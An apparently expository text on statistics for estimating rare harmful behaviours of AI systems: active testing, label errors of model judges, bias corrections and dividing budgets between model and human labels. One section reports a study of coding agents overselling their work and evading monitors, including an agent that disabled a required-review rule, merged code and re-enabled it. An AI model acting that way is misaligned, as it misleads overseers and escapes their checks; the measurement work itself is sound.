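The items that most improve a model in training are often poor choices for testing it. Some conversations are so ambiguous that reviewers disagree about them however many similar ones they have seen. Labelling more of them does little to improve a classifier, so good active-learning methods avoid them. But they still contribute to the error rate, so a test has to include its share of them. Kossen and colleagues compared a popular active-learning rule, which counts only the uncertainty that more data could remove, with a simpler rule that counts all uncertainty. The simpler rule gave more precise test results.

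The bias from choosing items also matters less in training than in testing. A flexible model overfits its training data, which makes its error there look too low, while active learning picks hard items, which make the error look too high. Farquhar and colleagues found that these biases partly cancel in neural networks. Correcting for the choice of items improved a simple linear model but made some neural networks slightly worse. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tried a type of network that overfits little, for which the correction should have helped, and found no reliable benefit. The bias still needs correcting in a test, because the tested model is fixed and did not learn from the test labels, so no overfitting offsets it.

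### When the surrogate is confident and wrong

For catastrophic behaviours, the worst case is a failure that the surrogate predicts to be safe. Kossen and colleagues saw a mild form of this on CIFAR-100, where the tested network's own uncertainty underestimated some of its largest losses by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks detected most of these mistakes. However, networks with similar training data can miss the same failures, and a rare kind of failure may be absent from all of their data.

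Suppose the surrogate in the invented population gives all 1,000 dangerous conversations the minimum chance of selection, which is a fifth of their chance in a random sample. A test with 5,000 labels would then contain 0.1 dangerous conversations on average, and about 90% of tests would contain none, compared with 61% under random sampling. Each dangerous conversation found would add 10,000 to the estimated total number of them. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its relative standard error would be 316%, the same as for a random sample with only 1,000 labels.

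Retraining the surrogate may not help. Until a dangerous conversation turns up, every new label is clean and tends to lower the predicted risk further. Once one turns up, retraining can help find others like it, so it is most useful when failures resemble each other.

A test's estimated error can also fail to show that its result is unreliable. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single test by bootstrapping the weighted losses, and their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time. But with yes-or-no labels, bootstrapping gives an error of zero when the sample contains no dangerous conversations.

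### Stopping when enough cases have turned up

Labels can also determine when a test ends, which biases the estimated rate even if every draw is random. Suppose a developer labels random conversations until the first dangerous one appears, at label n, and reports a rate of 1/n. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the reported rates would average about 9 in 10,000, because finding one early gives a very high estimate.

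In *On a method of estimating frequencies*, Haldane (1945) showed how to correct this. If the count stops at the k-th case, after n items, then (k − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate. The formula leaves out the last item because it is a case by design. For k = 2, the second case arrives at item n with probability (n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2), where p is the true rate. Multiplying this by the estimate, 1/(n − 1), gives p²(1 − p)^(n−2), which sums to p over all possible values of n, so the estimate is unbiased.

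The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the rule to rare fish. If it takes a catch of 10,000 fish to find 20 of a rare species, the estimated share is 19/9,999, or about 19 in 10,000, while plain division gives 20 in 10,000. When cases are rare and sampling stops at the kth one, plain division is too high by about 1/(k − 1) on average, which is about 5% for 20 cases and 100% for two.

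*Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) shows that stopping after k cases, where k is at least three, keeps the relative standard error below 1/√(k − 2) whatever the true rate. The error is under 24% with 20 cases and under 10% with 102. With a fixed number of labels, the precision depends on the rate that the developer is trying to find. Mendo and Hernando also show that ten cases are enough to get within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate with 95% confidence, and that no other estimator based on ten cases can guarantee a smaller factor. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) credits such work with showing that the approach is reliable for rare events.

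However, the number of labels needed is unpredictable. Finding 20 cases takes 200,000 random labels on average if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and 2 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Among the flagged conversations, where the rate is 80 in 10,000, it takes about 2,500. A developer could use Haldane's rule on the flagged conversations, but would still need a separate sample of the unflagged ones.

Stopping when a sample looks good biases the estimated failure rate downward. If the true rate is 6 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures. A developer who draws a new sample whenever the last one contained a failure, up to five samples in all, has a 23% chance of getting one without any. Reporting only that sample and its 95% upper limit would hide any failures in the earlier samples.

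Haldane's rule cannot be used with LURE. The rule assumes that each draw has the same chance of finding a case, and adaptive selection deliberately changes that chance. LURE also assumes that the number of labels, M, does not depend on the labelling results, so a developer using LURE should fix M before starting.

### Testing the next model on the old set

After paying for the labels, a developer will want to use the same items for the next model. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier observation that actively chosen datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms used to choose them. Reusing the items can make a new model look much safer than it is.

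Suppose the developer collects 500 of the old model's 1,000 dangerous conversations and adds 500 harmless ones. The old model fails on half of this set. Its successor handles 90% of the old failures safely, but fails in 1,000 conversations that the old model handled well. The successor fails on about 5% of the set, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but its true failure rate is 1.1 in 10,000, up from the old model's 1 in 10,000.

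The measured failure rate can fall even when the model has not changed. If each of 1,000 prompts makes a model fail in 1% of its answers, collecting one answer per prompt gives about ten failures. If the developer keeps those ten prompts and runs the same model on them again, the model will fail only about 1% of the time, because those prompts are no more likely to cause failures than the rest.

Such collections are still useful for checking that a known failure has not come back. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes how to find more failures by rerunning a model on prompts that it passed in a few tries but seems likely to fail if given more. The paper distinguishes this search from active testing, which aims to estimate performance.

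A test set is easier to reuse if the developer recorded each item's chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein explain that the developer can then use the weighted sample to estimate a different quantity, provided that the population is the same and every item that matters to the new quantity could have been selected. By the same reasoning, a developer can run a new model on the old inputs, label its answers and apply the old weights.

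The estimate will be unbiased but may be very imprecise, because the design gave high chances of selection to inputs on which the old model was likely to fail. If the successor's failures all fall on inputs that had the minimum chance, the relative standard error is again 316% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model tests, likewise warns that a few very large weights make adaptive estimates unstable. It recommends that researchers record every selection and check how well the chosen items cover the whole set.

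Marchant and Rubinstein advise anyone who expects to reuse a sample to include some items drawn at random from the original population. These items are not chosen to suit a particular model, so they are equally suitable for testing the old model and its successors. But if 1 in 10,000 conversations is dangerous, 1,000 random conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one.

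## Labelling error in OpenAI's count of mental-health emergencies

Wrong labels can make an estimate wrong even when the sample is random and correctly weighted. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even a very good labeller makes more mistakes than there are real cases. OpenAI faced this problem with its October 2025 estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. If the October rates of 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

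OpenAI defined the cases in written guides, which it calls taxonomies, and reviewed the definitions with outside specialists. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as isolated delusions. Some users and messages fall into more than one category, so adding the rates together would count them twice.

A system then flags the cases, and OpenAI explains that one sensitive enough to catch a useful share of them will also flag some harmless conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that they may change substantially as its methods improve. The post does not give the system's recall or false positive rate.

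OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious situations agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two clinicians would agree that often if each were right 82–87% of the time and their mistakes were independent. So judging responses is hard even for experts, but these rates don't measure how reliably anyone can spot a user in crisis among ordinary messages.

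### Why false positives dominate

Suppose a judge, meaning a language model that labels conversations, has recall r and false positive rate f, and the true rate is θ. The real cases add rθ to the measured rate, because the judge catches a share r of them. The harmless conversations make up 1 − θ of the population, and the judge wrongly labels a share f of those. Therefore

Measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

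In the invented population, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 900 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones as dangerous. The measured rate would be about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate. As with the fraud detector at this rate, most of the judge's positive labels (92%) would be wrong, even though it would label 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

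The measured rate also barely changes when the true rate does. If the number of dangerous conversations halved, the measured rate would fall by only 4%. If an update to the judge raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, the measured rate would rise by 9%, slightly more than if the number of dangerous conversations had doubled.

Missed cases distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour much less than false positives do. Dobi and colleagues explain in their account of Pinterest's system that low recall reduces the measured rate by a fixed proportion. The relative error from false positives is about f/θ, the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, so it grows without limit as the behaviour becomes rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall. With the judge above, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate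 of about 1%.

Sampling risky conversations more heavily doesn't remove this bias. In the stratified sample of 5,000, 4,166 conversations had not been flagged by the filter, and the judge would wrongly label about four of them as dangerous. Each error would add 2,376 to the estimated number of dangerous conversations.

A low measured rate puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. If OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania is the share that its system flagged, the system can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.01% of harmless messages. But a false positive rate that small could still account for the entire estimate. The true rate might be close to zero, or it might be 0.02% if the system detects only half of the cases and raises no false alarms.

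### Twelve million known negatives

A developer who knows r and f can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the example, the measured rate is 10.9 in 10,000 and f is 10 in 10,000. Subtracting f from the measured rate leaves 0.9 in 10,000, and dividing that by 0.899 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

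The developer has to estimate f by running the judge on conversations already known to be harmless. A small error in that estimate makes the corrected rate unusable. If the developer put f at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 2.1 in 10,000, and at 0.11% it would be slightly below zero.

With n known negatives, the standard error of the estimated f is √(f(1 − f)/n), and the correction divides this by r − f. For a relative standard error of 10%, the result must equal 1 in 100,000:

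√(0.001 × 0.999/n) / 0.899 = 0.00001.

This gives n ≈ 12 million. Estimating f itself to within 1 in 100,000 takes 10 million, and dividing by 0.899 raises the number. The invented population has fewer than 12 million conversations. If people can label without mistakes, they could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling 960,000 random conversations. Measuring recall takes far fewer examples, because 11 known cases would be enough for the same precision if they were a random sample of the real ones.

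| Judge's false positive rate | Measured rate | Positive labels that are right | Known negatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9 in 10,000 | 8% | 12 million |
| 0.01% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 47% | 1.2 million |
| 0.001% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 90% | 120,000 |

All three rows assume 90% recall and a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The measured rate in the last row is right only because 100 false positives happen to offset 100 missed cases.

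Researchers usually have far fewer known negatives than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and tested it on 94 pairs known to be different. GPT-5.4 got three of them wrong, so the study estimated f at 3.2% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. The exact 95% interval for f runs from about 0.7% to 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three suitable labels for one dataset of films, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

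The correction is also useless when a judge catches nothing, because no formula can recover the defect rate from a measured rate of zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

Some known negatives may be mislabelled. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 8,229 AI agent transcripts that were presumed harmless without being read, and estimates from a reviewed set that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A judge that correctly flagged one of the mislabelled transcripts would be charged with a false positive. For a rare behaviour, presuming that random conversations are harmless would make the correction useless, because the estimated f would equal the measured rate and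 the corrected rate would be zero whatever the true rate was.

Having experts check a sample of the judge's positive labels takes much less work. In the invented population, about 1,100 expert verdicts would be enough to estimate the share of those labels that are correct, with a relative standard error of 10%. The developer would still need to know the judge's recall to account for missed cases, and would have to repeat the check for every new model, because the share of correct labels depends on the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that Rogan and Gladen's correction can in principle be reused for other models if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on their answers.

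### Errors that vary with risk

A judge rarely makes mistakes equally often on all content. Dobi and colleagues show that the measured rate then depends on the view-weighted averages of the judge's recall and false positive rate. A validation set assembled for convenience can give quite different averages.

Suppose the judge wrongly labels 5% of the harmless conversations that the filter flagged, but only 0.05% of the other harmless ones. Its overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%, and it reports 10.8 in 10,000. A developer who validated the judge only on unflagged conversations would estimate f at 0.05% and the corrected rate at 6.5 in 10,000. Using only flagged conversations would give a corrected rate of minus 5.8%. Estimates of recall can be biased in a similar way, since most known cases come from places where they were easy to find.

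Pinterest draws its daily sample by risk score. Its remedy is to send a random part of that sample to human reviewers and apply the same weights to their labels. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but as a rule of thumb it applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. In the invented population f is 92% of the measured rate, so under this rule Pinterest would apply the correction where it is least stable.

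Collecting more labels doesn't solve this either. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changes in what people post cause more of the variation in the daily figures than sampling error does. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same sample and asks experts to check the positives that contribute most to the estimate.

### Severe misbehaviour in 2% of coding sessions

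Label errors are less of a problem for more common behaviours. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software for "overselling", where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9%. In one severe case, an agent switched off a rule requiring a reviewer's approval, merged its code and switched the rule back on.

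If the true rate were 2%, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would report 1.9%. But in Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 0.1% for severe overselling and 0.0% for severe monitor evasion. The 0.1% is only a handful of sessions, and a false positive rate of 0.1% could explain all of them.

Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and checked its labels in several stages. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a rough description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe verdicts and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. After several rounds of changes, they gave every case labelled severe to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the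 verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

These checks were aimed mainly at false positives, and Transluce does not report the judge's recall or false positive rate. The reported rates of severe cases could easily be too low, because the judge required proof in the transcript, and Transluce found that lies of omission were hard to detect. The sessions are also far from independent. One user, whose projects had explicit rules about code review, accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases.

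### Definitions and severity grades

Labellers need a written definition that covers borderline cases. Transluce's rubrics include worked examples of severe, mild and absent behaviour. In one, an agent lists a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. The rubric classifies this as overselling, but not severe, and marks it as a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgements would split about evenly.

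Zhang and colleagues show how an incomplete definition can cause labelling errors. Their judge could score an ordering agent only on personalisation, understanding the customer's intent and matching the brand's tone. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. Because it had no category for either, it recorded 113 of the notes as problems with the brand's tone. The automatic gate ignored the judge's scores, so better categories alone would not have stopped the faults.

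Longer instructions can raise both recall and the false positive rate. When Pinterest gave GPT-5.4 the full policy document in one policy area, recall was 10 percentage points higher than in another GPT-5.4 setup, but the false positive rate was also 5 points higher. The test used difficult items, so the false positive rate would probably rise much less on ordinary content. But for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a rise of even a hundredth of a percentage point would add as many false positives as there are real cases.

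Severity grades matter because mild cases can vastly outnumber serious ones. In SWE-chat, 34.7% of sessions contained some overselling and 14.7% some monitor evasion, but the severe form of each appeared in just under 2%. A slight change in what labellers count as "severe" could therefore change the severe rate a lot. Transluce did not test whether using grades makes the labels more accurate.

### Second opinions

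When several people label the same item independently, they can catch each other's mistakes. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers had recall about 3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 1.9 points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in the other.

If three labellers each had 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would have 97% recall and a false positive rate of about 0.0003%. The measured rate for the invented population would then be almost exactly right. But some conversations mislead all three labellers. If these made up a tenth of each labeller's false positives, the measured rate would be about 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate.

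Overall agreement is a poor guide to label quality when almost every conversation is harmless. If two of these labellers made errors independently, they would agree on 99.8% of all conversations, but each would agree with only 7.5% of the other's "dangerous" labels. A developer should therefore report agreement on those labels separately.

Labellers should also not see each other's verdicts, the judge's verdict or the screening score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its form showed labellers the judge's verdict, which biases their answers towards it. The paper did not measure the size of this bias, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

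When labels conflict, someone with more expertise has to decide between them, which is called adjudication. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, reviewers raised 147 suspected faults, and 85 survived a second check that tried to refute each one. Experts at Pinterest usually find that false positives are close to breaking the rules. They also examine heavily viewed positives that keep returning in the daily samples, and decide whether the cause is an unclear rule, a new kind of threat or a labelling mistake. OpenAI uses human review where a mistake could affect someone directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, specially trained people review a possible self-harm case before ChatGPT notifies a person the user has chosen.

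Reviewing only the positive labels reduces false positives but never recovers a missed case. If a second reviewer confirmed 90% of the real cases among them and rejected 99% of the false ones, the measured rate in the invented population would fall from 10.9 to 0.9 in 10,000. That is close to the true rate, but the two steps together would identify only 81% of the real cases.

### Cases that labellers overlook

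People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have found this mostly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and the effect may differ for people reading conversations. A labeller reading 5,000 random conversations from the invented population would probably never see a real case and could easily get used to clicking "harmless".

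The developer can test for this by planting known cases among the others and excluding them when it estimates the rate. If labellers find 45 of 50 planted cases, their estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. The test is informative only if the planted cases resemble real ones. They may be easier to spot than the cases labellers miss, because somebody has already found them.

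Planting dangerous cases may also keep labellers alert, but labellers who expect to find more of them can flag more harmless conversations by mistake. In the invented population, raising recall from 80% to 90% would find 100 more dangerous conversations, but if the false positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, the count would include 1,000 more harmless ones. The developer should therefore also plant harmless conversations that look dangerous and measure how many the labellers get wrong.

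## Dividing a budget between model labels and human labels

A model judge that makes too many mistakes to measure a rare behaviour on its own can still help identify which conversations humans should check. This could save a lot of money. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) assumes that each human judgement costs $5, or $50,000 for 10,000.

The basic design is two-phase sampling, in which a judge model labels many units cheaply and people then label a smaller sample. The developer can use the judge's labels to decide which units go in that sample. We treat the human labels as correct.

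### Checking what the judge flags and what it passes

The judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags about 10,900 of the 10 million conversations, and 900 of those are dangerous. The other 9,989,100 include the 100 it missed. Suppose reviewers label 2,500 conversations from each group.

The flagged sample contains about 206 dangerous conversations. Each represents 4.36 conversations in the flagged group, so the estimate for that group averages 900, with a standard error of about 53, or 6%. The unflagged sample contains no dangerous conversations 97.5% of the time. When it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12,000 missed cases, 120 times the real number.

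A better formula cannot lower that limit. If the judge had missed 11,900 cases, a sample of 2,500 unflagged items would contain none of them slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that ruled out 11,900 whenever the sample was clean would then be wrong too often to give 95% confidence. The developer knows the number of cases the judge caught to within a few per cent, but the total could be between about 900 and 13,000.

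The relative standard error for the total is 63%, and almost all of it comes from the unflagged group. Neyman's rule would therefore move most of the labels there, with 433 for flagged conversations and 4,567 for unflagged ones. This allocation lowers the error to 49% and the limit on missed cases to about 6,600.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in code-writing models when it compared several estimates of their failure rates with direct counts. Where the sampling covered failures most poorly, the importance-sampling estimates were far below the direct count, or far above it when a single rare failure dominated the result.

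### The judge's average plus a human correction

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two kinds of label without dividing the conversations into groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any machine-learning system that predicts labels. If f is the judge's label and Y the human one, then

Estimated rate = average of f over all conversations + average of (Y − f) over a random subset.

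The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Because the subset is random, the expected value of its average correction is the mean of Y − f over the whole population. Adding the mean of f cancels the judge's labels and leaves the mean of Y, the true rate. If a judge called every conversation dangerous, its average would be 100%, the correction would be the rate in the human-labelled subset minus 100%, and the sum would be the ordinary estimate from human labels alone.

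But an unbiased correction can add a lot of noise. In the invented population, the judge's rate is 10.9 in 10,000. A random subset of 5,000 conversations contains about five of its false positives, and each lowers the estimate by 2 in 10,000. If the subset contains no missed cases, the estimate is 2.9 in 10,000 with four false positives, 0.9 with five and minus 1.1 with six. The relative standard error is 449%, compared with 141% if the developer ignores the judge.

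*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's labels by a number λ, which is set according to the judge's quality. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the invented population, the best value is about 0.083, the share of flagged conversations that are really dangerous.

Even then, the relative standard error falls only from 141% to 136%. When the judge labels the whole population, PPI++ removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The judge is right 99.9% of the time, but this correlation is only 0.27, so PPI++ removes only about 7% of the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ already has the lowest variance attainable in large samples. Larger gains require a different way of choosing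 conversations for human labelling, since 5,000 random ones include only about five that the judge flagged.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let each item's chance of a human label depend on how likely the model is to be wrong about it. If π is that chance, and ξ is 1 when a person labels the item and 0 otherwise, the estimate over N items is

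Estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π].

Horvitz and Thompson's method can be applied to the corrections Y − f, where Y is the human label and f is the model label. Each correction is weighted by 1/π, where π is the item's probability of being sent for human labelling. Adding the weighted corrections to the model labels gives an unbiased estimate if π is above zero wherever the model could be wrong. For a fixed human-labelling budget, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(Y − f)²], given what is known about the item.

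Zrnic and Candès tested the method on already labelled data, aiming for 90% confidence intervals. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times in the main experiments. The table shows how many fewer labels active sampling needed for intervals of the same width.

| Quantity estimated | Saving compared with human labels alone | Saving compared with PPI on random items |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
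| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in census data | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

The intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, but none of these experiments estimated the rate of a rare event. The gains also depended on a good model. When the model was trained on only ten survey responses, active sampling could do worse than random sampling. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses fixed this.

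The practical rule for yes-or-no labels can work poorly for rare behaviours because it makes π proportional to the predicted chance of an error instead of to its square root. When every predicted risk is below 50%, the model's best guess is always "harmless", so the chance of an error equals the risk, and the rule is the same as Pinterest's γ = 1. Suppose the judge's scores correctly put the risk at 8.3% for flagged conversations and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. The rule would use 4,500 of the 5,000 labels on flagged conversations, and the relative standard error would be 141%, no better than without a judge.

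Zrnic and Candès also suggest mixing the rule with random sampling. An equal mixture reduces the error to 61%.

| Use of 5,000 human labels | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Random conversations, no judge | 141% |
| Random conversations, PPI | 449% |
| Random conversations, PPI++ with the best λ | 136% |
| Active sampling in proportion to predicted risk | 141% |
| Equal mixture of that rule and random sampling | 61% |
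| 2,500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged | 63% |
| 433 flagged and 4,567 unflagged | 49% |

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mixture of active and random sampling. They recommend selecting each item with probability proportional to π^(1−ρ), where π is the active rule's selection probability, ρ = 0 gives the active rule and ρ = 1 gives random sampling. In the invented population, setting ρ = ½ turns the risk-proportional rule into the square-root rule and reduces the error to 49%.

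They tested this on tasks including measuring misinformation in headlines and political bias in articles, using labels and confidence scores from OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. The model was often overconfident, so some of its mistakes had a tiny chance of being selected for human labelling and a huge weight if they were. As a result, standard active sampling often gave wide confidence intervals. The mixture was essentially never worse than random or active sampling.

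Choosing ρ requires knowing where the model makes mistakes. In the survey and census experiments, this information came from an initial batch of labels. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random batch of 1,000 labels would include about one false positive and almost never a missed case, so the developer would have to assume a value for ρ or estimate it from a more common behaviour.

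### Grouping by the judge's score

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply PPI++ separately within groups of items with similar judge scores. They use a separate λ for each group and weight each group's result by its share of the population. In one version, they also assign more human labels to groups where the judge's confidence scores suggest that its errors vary more.

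On 2,727 machine-written summaries from the larger Seahorse dataset, 300 human ratings with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. The intervals were up to about 20% narrower than with human ratings alone, compared with 10% for PPI++ without groups. On questions whose answers needed a supporting document, the improvement was from 20% to 30%.

Fisch and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, which suits common outcomes better than rare ones. In the invented population, the highest-scoring tenth would contain the 10,900 flagged conversations and nearly a million others. Even with the best allocation and the best λ in each group, the relative standard error would be about 81%. Splitting the conversations by the judge's verdict into two groups of very unequal size gives 49%.

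Another approach allows some bias in order to reduce noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's recall and false positive rate. They restrict the judge's two rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

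The restriction can backfire if the human sample contains no failures. The range for recall then comes entirely from the starting assumption that every value is equally likely, and it runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true 90%. In the invented population, 61% of random samples of 5,000 would contain no failures.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

PPI and active inference usually use intervals based on the normal distribution, and Fisch and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only as samples grow large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, but consider them appropriate for tests with thousands.

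Thousands of labelled items can still be too few when a behaviour is rare. With 2,500 labels in each group of the invented population, the unflagged sample usually contains no cases, so the calculated error is too small, as in the earlier stratified sample. A typical interval runs from about 800 to 1,000 cases, and only about 54% of the nominal 95% intervals contain the true total. With 433 labels in the flagged group and 4,567 in the unflagged group, about 87% do, mainly because the flagged estimate is noisier and its interval is wider.

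Some newer methods avoid the normal approximation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from human labels, then uses them in a test of the failure rate that controls the false-alarm rate even in small samples. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) builds intervals from e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid if researchers check the results repeatedly. It uses these intervals to estimate how common diabetes is. These methods can produce valid intervals, but they can't rule out 12,000 missed cases when humans have labelled 2,500 unflagged items and found no failures.

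The simplest option is for the developer to report the two groups separately, with an ordinary interval for the cases the judge caught and an exact upper limit for those it missed.

### How many conversations the judge should read

Judge labels also cost money. If each costs one cent, labelling all 10 million conversations costs $100,000, four times as much as 5,000 human labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Suppose the cheap rater labels T random items and the expensive one labels a random share p of them. Then

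Variance = (1/T) × (V − M + M/p)

Cost = T × (c + pC)

Here c and C are the prices of a cheap and an expensive label, V is the variance of the expensive labels and M is the average squared difference between the two raters. Raising p reduces the noise in the correction but leaves money for fewer items. The best share is

p = √[(c/C) × M/(V − M)].

If M is greater than V, the cheap rater is useless in this design, even if it is free. In the invented population, M is about ten times V, so this design should not use the judge.

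The judge becomes useful when people can label different shares of the flagged and unflagged conversations. If a judge label costs one cent, a human label costs $5, and the risk scores are correct, the best policy is for people to check every flagged conversation and about 1.9% of the others. A budget of $25,000 then pays for the judge to read 231,000 conversations and for people to label about 250 flagged and 4,290 unflagged ones. The relative standard error is 52%. Having the judge read all 10 million conversations and buying 5,000 human labels would reduce it only to 49% and would cost $125,000.

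Much higher precision still requires a large budget. A relative standard error of 10% would cost about $650,000, with $100,000 for the judge to read every conversation and $550,000 for people to label about 110,000 of them. Without a judge, people would need to label about 909,000 randomly chosen conversations, costing $4.5 million.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on comparisons between two older chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A small model served as the cheap rater, and a majority of ten verdicts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced the human label. When they set the policy using comparisons between other models, it needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate the win rate to within about five percentage points. They saved less when they had to learn the policy from the first 200 items.

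### Better screening or more labels

When people check the judge's labels, its recall matters much more than its false positive rate. With the best split of 5,000 labels, cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the relative standard error only from 49% to 46%. Raising recall from 90% to 99% reduces it to 18%, which would otherwise take about 35,000 labels. If a developer instead publishes the judge's uncorrected rate, false positives cause most of the error.

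Letting the judge flag many more harmless conversations can therefore be worthwhile. The earlier filter flagged 100,000 conversations, of which less than 1% were dangerous, but it caught 990 of the 1,000 cases and gave an error of 28%.

It is hard to tell whether recall has improved, because the labels on unflagged examples would usually all be clean whether or not it had, as with the two filters compared earlier.

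### Repeated labels and expert reviewers

A language model can give different verdicts on the same item, and averaging several reduces this variation. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives more queries to items on which the verdicts vary more. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. The judge with the lowest product of price and variance is the best value for a given item, since a judge that costs half as much can be queried twice as often. But repetition does not correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, so people still need to check some of the results.

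Repeated human labels are most useful on conversations that a first reviewer has marked dangerous. Suppose each reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless conversations as dangerous. Among 2,500 unflagged conversations there would be 2.5 false cases on average, and each would add about 4,000 to the estimated total. In the 2,500–2,500 design, rereading every conversation would double the number of human labels, while rereading only those marked dangerous would add about 211.

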